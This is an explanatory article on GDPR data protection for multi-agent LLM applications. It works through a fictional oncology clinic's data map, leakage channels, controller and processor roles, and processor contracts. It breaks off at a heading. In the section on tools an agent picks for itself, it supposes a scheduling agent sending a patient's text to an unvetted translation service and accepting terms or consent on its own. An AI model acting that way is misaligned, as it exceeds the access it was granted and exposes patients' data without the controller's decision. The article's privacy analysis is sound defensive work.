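# Privacy and data protection in multi-agent LLM applications

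## What a multi-agent application is and what the GDPR asks of it

A multi-agent LLM application is software in which several programs, called agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), divide a task and pass messages to one another. Each agent's model chooses the next step, calls outside tools such as a database or a calendar, and reads the results. Organisations can use these applications for jobs that involve several systems, such as arranging a business trip or answering questions from company records. If those records concern people in the European Union (EU), the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits what the application may do with them.

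The GDPR predates multi-agent applications and has no special rules for them. An organisation that uses them must still be able to show why it needs each piece of personal data, who receives it and how long they keep it. This is harder than with earlier software, because one request can set off a dozen messages between agents that neither the person the data describes nor the reader of the final answer sees.

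### How one agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a calendar or remember yesterday's conversation, so ordinary code around the model supplies both abilities. For each call, the code combines the builder's instructions, the user's request, the history so far and any earlier results into one body of text, the context. It sends the context to the model provider, the company or server that runs the model, and gets text back. That text may be an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named function with certain values, such as "find free slots on 14 May". The code runs the function, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the code reaches a limit on steps. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of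 agent privacy, traces this pattern to ReAct, a framework that alternated a model's written reasoning with actions in an outside environment.

Each step of the loop sends the context to the model provider again, so a diagnosis that enters at the second step goes out again at every later step unless the code trims it. The model also decides what to look up as it runs, so nobody can list beforehand the documents an agent will touch, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which expects organisations to state their purposes in advance.

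Builders add memory as a separate component. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one run, from long-term memory, which carries over between sessions. Long-term memory may hold facts about a user, records of past events or rules for doing a task. The AEPD counts the system's logs of its own operation as another kind of memory, one that builders tend to overlook.

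Builders choose how much of this a person watches. The AEPD describes a range from agents that only propose actions for a human to carry out to agents that act while a human watches. With a chatbot, a builder could protect privacy at one point by filtering the answer before the user saw it. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this single checkpoint because they read from many stores at once, handle sensitive text in intermediate steps, keep data across sessions and often hold wider permissions than the task requires. They add that every redaction makes an agent's answers less useful. Research on these risks has lagged. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. The other 8% covered leakage through agents and two other topics.

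### Why builders use several

Several narrow agents can work in parallel, can belong to different teams, and are easier to test than one agent that does everything. A single agent could in principle do the same work, but as its instructions and list of tools grow, the model has more chances to pick the wrong tool. Splitting the work can protect privacy, since an agent that holds only a phone number and a calendar cannot reveal a bank account, but every hand-over between agents creates another copy of the data it contains.

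The topology, meaning which agents can message each other, matters most. In a coordinator-worker arrangement, which the AEPD calls centralised, one agent takes the request, delegates parts of it to workers and collects their results. The workers need no information about each other, and the coordinator tends to see everything. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, any agent can message any other. No agent necessarily sees everything, but there are far more paths to monitor. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs (n(n−1)/2 for n agents), compared with 9 links between a coordinator and nine workers. A hierarchical arrangement has several levels of coordinators. It has as few links as the coordinator-worker arrangement, but a value sent from the top to a worker at the bottom passes through the context of every agent in between. The AEPD also lists a sequential arrangement, in which each agent passes its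 output to the next.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Agent-to-agent protocols, such as A2A, connect agents to one another, including agents run by different organisations. Both standardise how messages are sent, but the builder still has to decide which fields to include.

### The clinic

The examples from here on use a fictional oncology clinic in Spain, which gives its patients an assistant that can move an appointment and file a claim for travel costs with the patient's insurer. The patient's record has eight fields. A coordinator agent receives the request and delegates to two workers: a scheduling agent, which uses a calendar service, and a claims agent, which uses the insurer's interface. Outside companies run the logging service and the language model behind all three agents. The logging service stores a trace of each step so that developers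 can find faults.

Each agent has an allowed set, the fields it needs for its part of the task:

| Field | Coordinator | Scheduling agent | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | yes | yes |
| Date of birth | no | no | no |
| Phone | no | yes | no |
| National ID number | no | no | yes |
| Diagnosis | no | no | no |
| Medication | no | no | no |
| Appointment time | yes | yes | yes |
| Bank account number | no | no | yes |

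The easy way to build this is to give every agent the whole record and rely on the model to ignore what it does not need. That puts eight values in each of the three agents' contexts, 24 in total, when only nine are allowed under the table. The other fifteen serve no purpose, and the patient, who sees only a two-line confirmation with the new time, cannot tell that the agents received them.

### The GDPR's vocabulary

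Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information that relates to a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly. If the clinic replaces a patient's name with "Patient 4471" and keeps the key in another database, the record remains personal data in the clinic's hands, because the clinic can reverse the substitution. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation and treats it as a way to reduce risk. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting, combining, transmitting and erasing personal data, so every message between the clinic's agents that carries a patient's name is processing, even if the message stays within the clinic.

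Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data, which includes data on health, religion, political opinions, sexuality and a few similar matters, unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and the provision of care by people under a duty of professional secrecy. In the clinic's record, the diagnosis and medication are special category data, but the bank account and national ID number are not. The appointment time can also be health data, because the GDPR's definition covers the provision of health care where it reveals something about a person's health, as a named person's appointment at an oncology clinic does. The calendar company therefore holds health data even if it never receives a diagnosis.

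A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller. The model provider and the logging company look like its processors, although that depends on what they do with the data.

An agent cannot be a controller or a processor, since both definitions cover only people and organisations. The AEPD classes agents as "means" of processing, and suggests starting the analysis by imagining people in their place, then asking what the technology changes. For example, an agent might notice a business trip in an employee's diary and book it. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same job with the same data, and the questions about purpose and necessity would be the same. At the clinic, a receptionist who asked a colleague to move an appointment would not hand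 over the medication list, and the coordinator agent has no better reason to do so.

Article 5 then sets out the principles that all processing must satisfy:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and must be open with people about what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one.
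- Data minimisation: the controller may process only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: the controller must correct or erase wrong data without delay.
- Storage limitation: data that identifies people may stay only as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must protect data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to demonstrate that it meets the other six.

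Agents strain every one of these, some much more than others, and the clinic will have to go through them one by one.

Some of this wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 22 October 2026) reports that the member states had agreed to keep the present definition, while the European Parliament had not yet taken a position. The member states' text also contains an exemption for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*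 (2026). The exemption could eventually matter to the clinic, but it is only a negotiating position, so the clinic should build for the law in force.

### Keeping outsiders out, and limiting insiders

Data minimisation applies even to people who have authority to see the data. This makes it different from confidentiality, which means keeping data from anyone without that authority. People with a computer security background tend to read "data protection" as confidentiality.

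Suppose the clinic's coordinator sends the full record to the scheduling agent over an encrypted link, and both run on the clinic's own servers. No outsider has seen the data, but the scheduling agent holds five fields it does not need, which is a minimisation problem that encryption does not fix. Now suppose the coordinator sends only the three fields in the table, but the calendar company leaves its database open to the internet. Confidentiality has failed even though the clinic minimised the data well, and sending fewer fields only made the failure less harmful.

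The distinction is not absolute, since the confidentiality principle also covers unauthorised processing by insiders, such as a nurse who looks up a neighbour's file. It still matters for agents because their builders usually grant them broad access. The AEPD warns that agents with uncontrolled access to an organisation's repositories can end up processing data on a massive scale, contrary to the minimisation principle, even without an attacker.

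### Contextual integrity

Data minimisation limits the use of personal data to what a task needs, but some tasks need data that the application should not disclose. If a caller asks when a neighbour's next appointment is, the assistant needs the neighbour's record to answer, but it should still refuse. Researchers on agent privacy most often explain why with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from surveillance in public places, which existing theories of privacy handled poorly, and argues that each social setting has its own norms about who may collect and pass on what information. A flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms.

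Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Judging a flow requires specifying all five. For example, people filmed by a street camera cannot look back at whoever watches the recording, as they could at a passer-by who saw them. The transmission principle is therefore different, even if the other four parameters are the same.

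At the clinic, the claims agent sends the insurer a patient's appointment time so that the insurer can refund the trip. Few patients would object. Sending the same information to the patient's employer would be a serious breach. It would also be a breach if the insurer then used the appointment time to reprice the patient's policy.

Nissenbaum refuses to equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation, so her test and the GDPR's can disagree. If an agent includes a diagnosis in an insurance claim for a train fare, the norms of health insurance may well allow it, because insurers often see diagnoses when they pay for treatment. Minimisation rules it out because the claim doesn't require the diagnosis. For developers, the combined test in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents disclose through tool calls, is more useful. It requires a disclosure to be both appropriate for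 the recipient and necessary for the user's task. Under this test, an agent can share a postal address to arrange a delivery but not in a product-support request, even though it has legitimate access to the address in both cases.

Someone still has to write the norms down. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" and objects that existing implementations mostly use fixed norms taken from legal codes, crowdsourced opinion or the researchers' own judgement, whereas real norms change with roles and circumstances. The criticism is fair and applies to the clinic's table, which specifies the recipient and the type of information but takes the subject, the sender and the transmission principle for granted. If the claims agent keeps the bank account number and uses it a month later to chase an unpaid bill, it has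 received only information the table allows, but the patient would still have good reason to complain.

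## Listing every place the personal data goes

Before the clinic can judge whether it uses a patient's data lawfully, it needs a list of the places the data reaches. The AEPD treats this as part of accountability. The controller must document the data flows and identify which third parties take part in each system and in what role. It is better to build the list by following a real request through the application than by reading design documents, because the model chooses some of the steps as it runs.

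### One request, step by step

Suppose a patient asks the assistant to move an appointment from 14 May to the following week and to claim back the train fare.

1. The clinic's code sends the request and the patient's data to the model provider as the coordinator's context. The model returns an instruction for the scheduling agent.
2. The scheduling agent's first model call produces a tool call, and the calendar service moves the appointment to a free slot. Its second call reads the calendar's reply and reports the new time to the coordinator.
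3. The coordinator's second call produces an instruction for the claims agent.
4. The claims agent makes three calls: one to ask the insurer whether the policy covers the trip, one to submit the claim, and one to report the claim's reference number to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator's third call writes the confirmation.

The patient sees two lines of text, but the logging service records all eight model calls, four messages between agents and three tool calls.

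The absence of personal data in the final answer is therefore weak evidence that it is absent elsewhere in the system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes an audit of healthcare workflows in which a scheduling agent returned a confirmation that would have passed any check of the final output, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

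### Seven channels, and an eighth

*AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent applications, lists seven channels that make a good checklist for a data map. The last row of this table is an addition to that list.

| Channel | At the clinic | Who receives it | Does the patient see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The confirmation | The patient | Yes |
| Inter-agent messages | Instructions to the workers and their reports | The other agents | No |
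| Tool inputs | Name, phone and appointment time in a booking request | The calendar company or the insurer | No |
| Tool results | The new slot, and anything else the calendar returns | The agent that made the call | No |
| Shared memory | A note that the patient prefers mornings | Any agent that can read the store, including in later runs | No |
| Logs | The trace of each step | The logging company and the clinic's developers | No |
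| Saved files | A copy of the claim form | Anyone with access to the folder | Only if the clinic sends it |
| Context sent to the model provider | Everything an agent has in front of it, at every call | The model provider | No |

Tool results are easy to overlook because they bring data into the agent. If the scheduling agent requests free slots and the calendar returns the whole day's bookings, the agent now holds the names of other oncology patients. So the map has to record whose data each channel carries as well as which fields.

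None of the seven channels covers the model provider. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat data in an agent's context as internal exposure, which the agent needs to do its work, and count a leak only when disallowed data appears in one of the channels. That is reasonable if the clinic runs the model on its own servers, but if another company runs it, the context leaves the clinic with every call. For example, in their own experiments they called the test models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, and neither OpenRouter nor the providers fit any of the seven channels.

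The eighth channel also blurs the taxonomy's distinction between internal channels (inter-agent messages and shared memory) and external ones (the other five). As long as the clinic rents its model, every message between its agents passes through the provider, so none is internal. For example, when the coordinator sends an instruction to the scheduling agent, the provider's model writes it, and the clinic's code then sends it back to the provider as part of the scheduling agent's context.

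### Why the copies multiply

Since each model call re-sends the context, a field that enters at call *k* of an *n*-call run is sent *n* − *k* + 1 times, unless the code removes it. In a run of 50 calls, a field that enters at the second call is sent 49 times.

If the clinic's code loads each agent's fields into its context before its first call and leaves them there, the number of field copies sent to the provider is each agent's calls times its fields, added up over the agents.

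| Agent | Model calls | Copies if it gets the whole record | Copies if it gets only its allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Scheduling agent | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Claims agent | 3 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Total | 8 | 64 | 24 |

Which fields are removed matters more than the drop from 64 copies to 24. Diagnosis, medication and date of birth, which were each sent out eight times, now never leave the clinic. The name and the appointment time still go out eight times each, because every agent needs them. These repeated copies make erasure harder, since a provider or a logging service may store each call as a separate record, though eight copies of a name at one company are not eight times as harmful as one.

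The lower figure assumes that the clinic's code loads the claims agent's fields straight from the patient record, because the coordinator is not allowed to hold the bank account number and so cannot pass it on. If the data goes through the coordinator instead, the coordinator's context must hold all five fields that the two workers need. It then sends 3 × 5 = 15 copies, and the total rises to 33. If the claims agent quotes the bank account number in its report, the coordinator's last call sends that number out once more.

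Two features of current services make these copies harder to see. The first is prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its earlier processing of text that recurs at the start of successive calls. This makes the calls cheaper, but the text is still part of the input. The second is that some providers store the history themselves. OpenAI's *Agents API*, for example, keeps the state of a session so that the application does not have to rebuild the context. The clinic's network logs would then record the bank account number leaving only once, although the model processes it at every later call and the provider now stores it. A later section covers the terms of that storage.

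### What the tools and the provider learn

The AEPD calls an agent's requests to internet services "de facto partial outputs". Like a final answer, they go to outsiders, but they are not addressed to the user, so the user and the controller may both miss them. The requests can also reveal something about a person without naming them. Suppose the clinic gives the claims agent a web search tool, and the agent looks up the train fare from a village of 300 people to the station beside the oncology clinic on 21 May. The search company receives no field of the record, but a neighbour who saw the query might well guess who the patient is.

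The model provider receives the most personal data. The clinic gave the phone number to one worker and the bank account number to another so that neither would hold both. But the same company runs the model behind all three agents, so it receives everything any of them is allowed to see: name, phone number, national ID number, appointment time and bank account number. It can use the name to link the rest. Dividing the data between agents protects the patient from a fault in one agent but does little to limit what the provider learns.

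The same thing happens on a larger scale when an organisation uses one model for several purposes. The AEPD points out that the model's logs then hold the prompts and outputs from all of them, which can include data on employees who use the system and third parties who have nothing to do with its purpose. This increases the risk of profiling and the damage from a breach, particularly when an outside company runs the model. If the clinic later adds an assistant that drafts staff rotas and uses the same provider, the provider's logs will cover nurses as well as patients.

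### Recipients that nobody listed

Some recipients appear in no design document:

- Tool servers: a third party may run the MCP server behind a tool, and that server may call other companies' services in turn.
- Sub-processors: these are the companies that a supplier itself relies on, such as the cloud host of the calendar service.
- Fallback models: builders often configure a second model for times when the main one is unavailable, and a different company may run it.
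- Agents that staff build themselves: the AEPD warns that some agent-building tools are so easy to use that unqualified employees deploy agents outside the organisation's policies, and calls the problem "BYOAgentic".
- Monitoring services: developers add these to find faults, and they can receive almost everything.

Sentry's *Data Privacy* describes a typical case. Sentry is a service that developers use to track errors, and its integrations for AI agents collect prompts, model responses, tool call arguments and tool results by default. Sentry scrubs less from this content by default than from other data, so that conversations stay readable. It masks email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers (IBANs), US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a kind of access key). At the clinic, this would mask the bank account number but leave the name, phone number, diagnosis,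 medication and Spanish national ID number.

Sentry's default has also changed. Before version 3.0, Sentry left out prompts and responses unless the developer opted in. Its integration for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, turns on automatically when that library is installed. A developer who upgrades Sentry to fix an unrelated bug could therefore start sending patients' data to another company without deciding to.

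The Agents SDK also has its own tracing, which is on by default and sends traces to OpenAI, according to Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud*. In the library's code on GitHub, the setting that includes model and tool inputs and outputs in those traces defaults to true. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a third-party tracing add-on, also records prompts and completions unless the developer turns this off.

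Turning one log off may leave another running. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports disabling the SDK's tracing and then setting the two variables that keep model and tool data out of its logs. The developer says the traces stopped, but the data still appeared in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard. The variables probably control only the log that the library writes on the developer's own machine, while the dashboard lists calls that the provider has stored. Whatever the cause, each log needs its own row in the map.

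### Finding them with a test patient

The most reliable way to find these recipients is to run the application with test data and search for where it ends up. The clinic can invent a patient whose eight values occur nowhere else, such as a made-up surname and an unused phone number. It can then send the request through the assistant and search every trace, log, database, folder and supplier dashboard for those values. El Yagoubi and colleagues also plant unique marker strings in their test data. A match is almost certain proof that the data got there.

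Real runs reveal data flows that a map drawn from the design would probably miss. In a demonstration that El Yagoubi and colleagues built with deliberate flaws, a portfolio-management application told its agents to verify a client's bank account number (IBAN) with the calculator tool.

After tracing a successful run, the clinic should also block the main model and make a tool return an error, because fallback models receive data only when the main model fails and error reports often contain more data than ordinary logs. It should then compare the trace with a record of its servers' outgoing connections. Any address that appears only in the connection record belongs to a recipient that the trace missed.

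Searching for exact values misses paraphrases, such as "is having chemotherapy" in place of the name of a drug, and paraphrases made up most of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected. Traces can also be incomplete. The service described in OpenAI's *Observability and usage* lets developers export traces and attributes each turn to the agent that took it, but it doesn't indicate when it has truncated a command's output. A trace also ends at the tool, so the clinic can learn what the calendar company does with a booking, and which sub-processors see it, only by reading contracts and asking.

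### What frameworks pass on by default

The quickest way to reduce the number of places personal data goes would be for agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, to limit what one agent passes to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested four (LangChain 0.1, CrewAI 0.83, AutoGPT 0.5 and MetaGPT 0.8) and found no mechanism in any of them for intercepting messages between agents or monitoring what goes into memory. Messages between agents exposed disallowed fields far more often than final answers did. The tested versions are old, and later ones may behave differently.

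Newer documentation for other frameworks describes some changes, though few concern privacy. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that when one agent hands a conversation to another in the Agents SDK, the new agent sees the entire history by default, and that developers can supply a filter. Version 0.6.0 began condensing the history into a single message, but the next release, in 2026, made this optional again, according to its notes, *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. Condensing would not have solved the privacy problem, because it doesn't check the history for personal data. Inspect, a framework for testing AI systems, has a similar default. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Multi Agent*, the receiving agent sees the full history except for system messages, which Inspect removes because they tend to confuse other agents.

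Newer services give each agent a separate context. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, agents work in parallel in isolated contexts, which Anthropic presents as a way to get better and faster results. Isolation also helps privacy, because a worker no longer inherits the whole conversation. But the delegating agent writes the task description and can still put the full record into it.

In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, which was still in beta in November 2026, each subagent keeps its own context, but the model that starts it decides how much of the history to pass on. All the agents have access to the same tools, so the clinic's scheduling agent could call the insurer's interface. The application can read the sender and recipient of each message between agents, but it receives the content only in encrypted form. The clinic could therefore use those messages to map which agents communicate,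 but not which fields of personal data they share.

None of these defaults checks whether the receiving agent needs every field in a message, so the clinic has to write that check itself.

### The columns of a usable map

The GDPR already requires most controllers to keep a record of processing activities, including categories of data, recipients, transfers outside the EU and retention periods. The AEPD notes that the law sets only a minimum for this record, so the clinic can extend it instead of starting a separate document. Each row should describe one flow from one sender to one recipient, such as the flow from the claims agent to the logging service.

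| Column | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent or program that the data leaves | Claims agent |
| Channel | One of the eight | Logs |
| Recipient | The company and system, with any sub-processors | Logging company and its cloud host |
| People | Whose data it is | The patient |
| Fields sent | What the test run found | Name, national ID number, appointment time, bank account number |
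| Fields needed | The recipient's allowed set | None: step names, times and error codes are enough |
| Purpose | Why the recipient gets the data | Finding faults |
| Role | Controller or processor | Processor, subject to the contract |
| Country | Where the recipient stores or reads the data | Ireland |
| Retention | How long the recipient keeps it | 30 days |
| Evidence | The trace, contract or reply that supports the row, with its date | Test run of 3 June |

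The two field columns are the most useful, because any field that appears under "sent" but not under "needed" is a fault to fix. There are four such fields here, even though the claims agent itself held nothing outside its allowed set. The map goes out of date quickly, so the clinic should repeat the test run whenever it changes a model, a tool or a library version.

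## Deciding who is legally responsible for each data flow

The clinic's legal duties for each flow depend on the recipient's role, which is recorded in the "role" column of the data map. If the recipient is a processor, the clinic needs a specific kind of contract with it and remains responsible for the processing. If the recipient is a controller, the clinic needs a legal ground for sharing the data and has little control over what happens to it afterwards.

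### The test looks at who decides

The usual reference is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under its functional test, roles depend on what each organisation actually does. A company that decides why and how to process the data is a controller, even if its contract calls it a processor. The test applies to each operation separately, so the same company can be a controller for one and a processor for another.

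The controller must decide the purpose of the processing and its essential means, meaning which data is processed, about whom, for how long, and who has access. A processor may choose non-essential means, such as the software and the detailed security measures. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records. The payroll company is a processor even though it picks its own software. The bank that makes the payments is a controller because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep it.

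A controller does not have to see the data. The clinic is the controller for traces in the logging service even if none of its staff ever open them.

An agent can be neither controller nor processor, however independently it works. In an example from the EDPB, a company remains the controller even though its marketing department chooses the customers, data and media for a campaign with considerable independence. Employees who take data for their own purposes can become controllers themselves, but an agent cannot, so the clinic has nobody to pass the responsibility to when its agent acts outside its instructions.

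The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the UK GDPR, takes the same view. According to its *Data protection and privacy risks*, agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Developers and deployers may lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but they still choose whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

A processor must also be a separate organisation from the controller. Messages between the clinic's own agents therefore create no new legal roles, so the clinic only has to classify the outside companies that receive them.

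### The Spanish regulator's cases

The AEPD applies the test to agents by looking at what an agent sends to an outside service and what it gets back. If everything runs on the organisation's own machines, there is nobody else to classify. Otherwise, its guidance distinguishes six situations:

| What happens | Role of the outside organisation | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up general information, and the service cannot link the request to a user | None | A train timetable |
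| The agent sends nothing personal, but the service links requests to a user in order to provide the service | Processor | A translation tool that saves each employee's history |
| The agent sends personal data to a service that carries out part of the task | Processor | The model provider, the calendar company and the logging company |
| The agent fetches personal data that another organisation holds for its own purposes | Controller | A train company that supplies a patient's receipt |
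| The agent sends personal data to an organisation that uses it for its own purposes | Controller | The insurer |
| The organisation buys a whole agent as a service | Processor | The supplier of a ready-made scheduling agent |

The insurer is the easiest to classify, because one of the AEPD's examples is a health facility whose agent automatically sends expense data to an insurance company. The clinic and the insurer are both controllers. The clinic is responsible for sending only the fields the claim needs, and the insurer is responsible for what it does with that data.

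The logging company is probably a processor, even if it sells fault-finding tools and has no interest in patients. The EDPB says that an IT firm providing general support is a processor because it inevitably has systematic access to personal data, but a consultant who fixes one bug and might see a record by accident is not. A service that stores a trace of every agent step is much closer to the support firm.

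The first row of the table covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a search for a fare from a village of 300 people points to one patient, the search company does have a legal role.

The AEPD's third row is too broad. If the claims agent booked taxis for patients, that row would make the taxi firm a processor. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company books a taxi for an employee and gives the employee's name. The taxi firm receives personal data to carry out a task, but it is a controller because it designed the booking platform for its own business and decides what data to collect and how long to keep it. The EDPB's example is the better guide because it classifies the firm by what it decides. The AEPD probably agrees, since elsewhere in its list it treats a car rental agency as a controller.

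There is little other guidance to compare the list with. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, found that no other European authority had published anything as in-depth on agents.

### Is the model provider really a processor?

The clinic's model provider wrote the terms, set the default retention period and chose its own hosting companies. Several of these decisions look like decisions about essential means, but the EDPB accepts that a processor can offer a standardised service on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, provided the customer receives a detailed description and makes the final decision to approve it. The clinic is then the controller because it chose the service for its own purposes.

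Respondents contested this when the EDPB consulted on its 2020 draft. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how much influence technology providers have over the purposes and means of processing when the parties' power is clearly unequal. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines*, called the broad interpretation of controllership "somewhat misguided" and argued that who is a controller mattered less than before because the GDPR had already placed more duties on processors.

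The final text kept the broad interpretation. It also states that a small customer's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting unlawful terms. This is hard on the clinic, which is responsible for a design it cannot change. Its only real option is to choose a different provider before it signs.

### Providers that use prompts for themselves

If the model provider also trains new models on the clinic's prompts, it is still a processor when it answers them but becomes a controller for the training. In a parallel example from the EDPB, a marketing firm that uses a client's customer database to develop its own business becomes a controller for that use and infringes the GDPR.

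If the clinic's contract permits the training, the clinic has agreed to disclose patients' data for another company's purpose. It then needs its own legal ground, including an Article 9 exception for the health data. The AEPD accepts that such further uses can be lawful, but it expects the controller to find out about them. It also lists security as an example, so the same question arises when a provider reads prompts to detect misuse. The next section covers which grounds would be valid and the Irish regulator's December 2026 statement on training.

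The clinic may also share responsibility for sending the data. In the *Fashion ID* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data. The EDPB concludes that choosing another organisation's tool for one's own purposes will probably amount to a joint decision on the means of processing. By analogy, a clinic that knowingly uses a provider that trains on prompts could be a joint controller for the transmission, though not for the later training. The analogy is imperfect because the shop wanted the button's publicity, whereas the clinic gains nothing from the training. The clinic can avoid the problem with a contract that rules out training.

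### Tools and terms that an agent picks for itself

Suppose the scheduling agent receives a message in Romanian, finds a free translation service online and sends it the text. The patient's words have gone to a company the clinic has never heard of. Who has access to the data is one of the essential means, so the clinic should have made that choice.

If the translation company acts for the clinic, it is a processor even without a written contract, and the lack of one is an infringement for which authorities can fine both companies. The EDPB adds that an unclear relationship may leave the disclosure without a legal basis. The AEPD expects organisations that build their own agents to determine which services the agents will use and to review the terms of each. In practice, this means a closed list of tools that only a person can add to.

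The AEPD warns that an agent might, by mistake or because of an attack, give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf in exchange for access to something like a news service. Under the GDPR, consent must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes. An agent clicking "accept" on a text that nobody has read does not meet that standard, and the clinic's agent has no authority to consent for a patient anyway.

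Whether the agent's click binds the clinic to a contract is a separate question that depends on national contract law. If the click is binding, the clinic may have accepted terms that fall short of what the GDPR requires of a contract with a processor. The AEPD would tolerate new relationships of this kind only if users cannot be mistaken about whom they are dealing with and there is some control over the agent's consents. The simplest control is to make the agent stop at any request for consent or acceptance and ask a person.

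### Agents from two organisations

Suppose the insurer replaces its interface with its own agent, and the two agents work out between them which documents a claim needs. This usually does not make the two organisations joint controllers, even though their agents reach an agreement about personal data. For joint control, the EDPB requires both organisations to take part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing, either through a common decision or through separate decisions that complement each other so closely that the processing could not take place without both.

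In the EDPB's example, a travel agency sends customers' details to an airline and a hotel chain to make bookings. Each company uses the data for its own business, so the three are separate controllers. If they then build a shared booking platform and agree on what it stores and who can see it, they become joint controllers for the platform. Each remains solely responsible for its processing outside the platform.

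The clinic and the insurer are like the first stage of that example. The clinic wants to help its patient recover the fare, and the insurer wants to settle a claim under its policy. They would move to the second stage if they gave both agents a shared memory, decided together what to keep in it, and used it for a common aim such as reducing missed appointments. The EDPB also cautions that seemingly separate steps may together form a set of operations with a joint purpose. This is a risk when an exchange consists of dozens of short messages, so the clinic should assess it as a whole.

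Joint controllers must agree on who handles which duties and make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. A patient could exercise rights against either controller, whatever the agreement's terms.

### Private users

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. A patient who connects an assistant to a private mailbox to sort letters from the clinic therefore needs no legal ground, even though the mailbox contains other people's data. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the assistant.

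The AEPD's guidance excludes domestic use. The ICO discusses it and puts more of the burden on suppliers. It expects most people to get their assistants from outside companies, and notes that these products may combine data from many services, including information about people the user deals with. Because members of the public are unlikely to be able to maintain safeguards themselves, the ICO says suppliers should have good governance in place before the sale and make sure the product suits its customers.

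The supplier's role is less certain. The EDPB does not treat an email provider as the controller of message contents if it only transmits them. An assistant reads the messages and acts on them, so the comparison with an email provider is weak. A supplier that decides for itself what the assistant remembers, and for how long, is probably a controller for that memory.

The exemption would not cover a clinic nurse who connected the same assistant to a work mailbox. The EDPB presumes that an organisation controls the processing its employees do in the course of its activities, so the clinic would be responsible for an agent it might not know about.

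### What the contract with a processor must contain

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding written contract with each processor. The contract must state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data, and the people concerned. The EDPB does not accept "personal data" as a description, and a contract covering health data must specify what kind. The clinic could write "names, phone numbers, national ID numbers, bank account numbers and appointment times of oncology patients, sent to a language model to arrange appointments and travel claims".

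The processor must then commit itself to:

- act only on the clinic's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad;
- bind everyone with access to the data to confidentiality;
- take security measures, in enough detail for the clinic to judge whether they are adequate;
- engage other processors only with the clinic's written authorisation;
- help the clinic answer patients' requests, such as a request for erasure;
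- help with security, breach notifications and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the clinic chooses;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

A contract should not just repeat these duties but explain how the processor will meet them, including, for example, how many hours it has to report a breach. A later section covers the clauses on retention.

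Most providers supply their own standard contract, which the EDPB accepts. But a provider must notify the clinic directly and get its approval before changing the terms, and publishing the new version on a website is not enough. The clinic must also keep checking the processor's guarantees after it signs, which is another reason to repeat the test run with the invented patient.

### Chains of sub-processors

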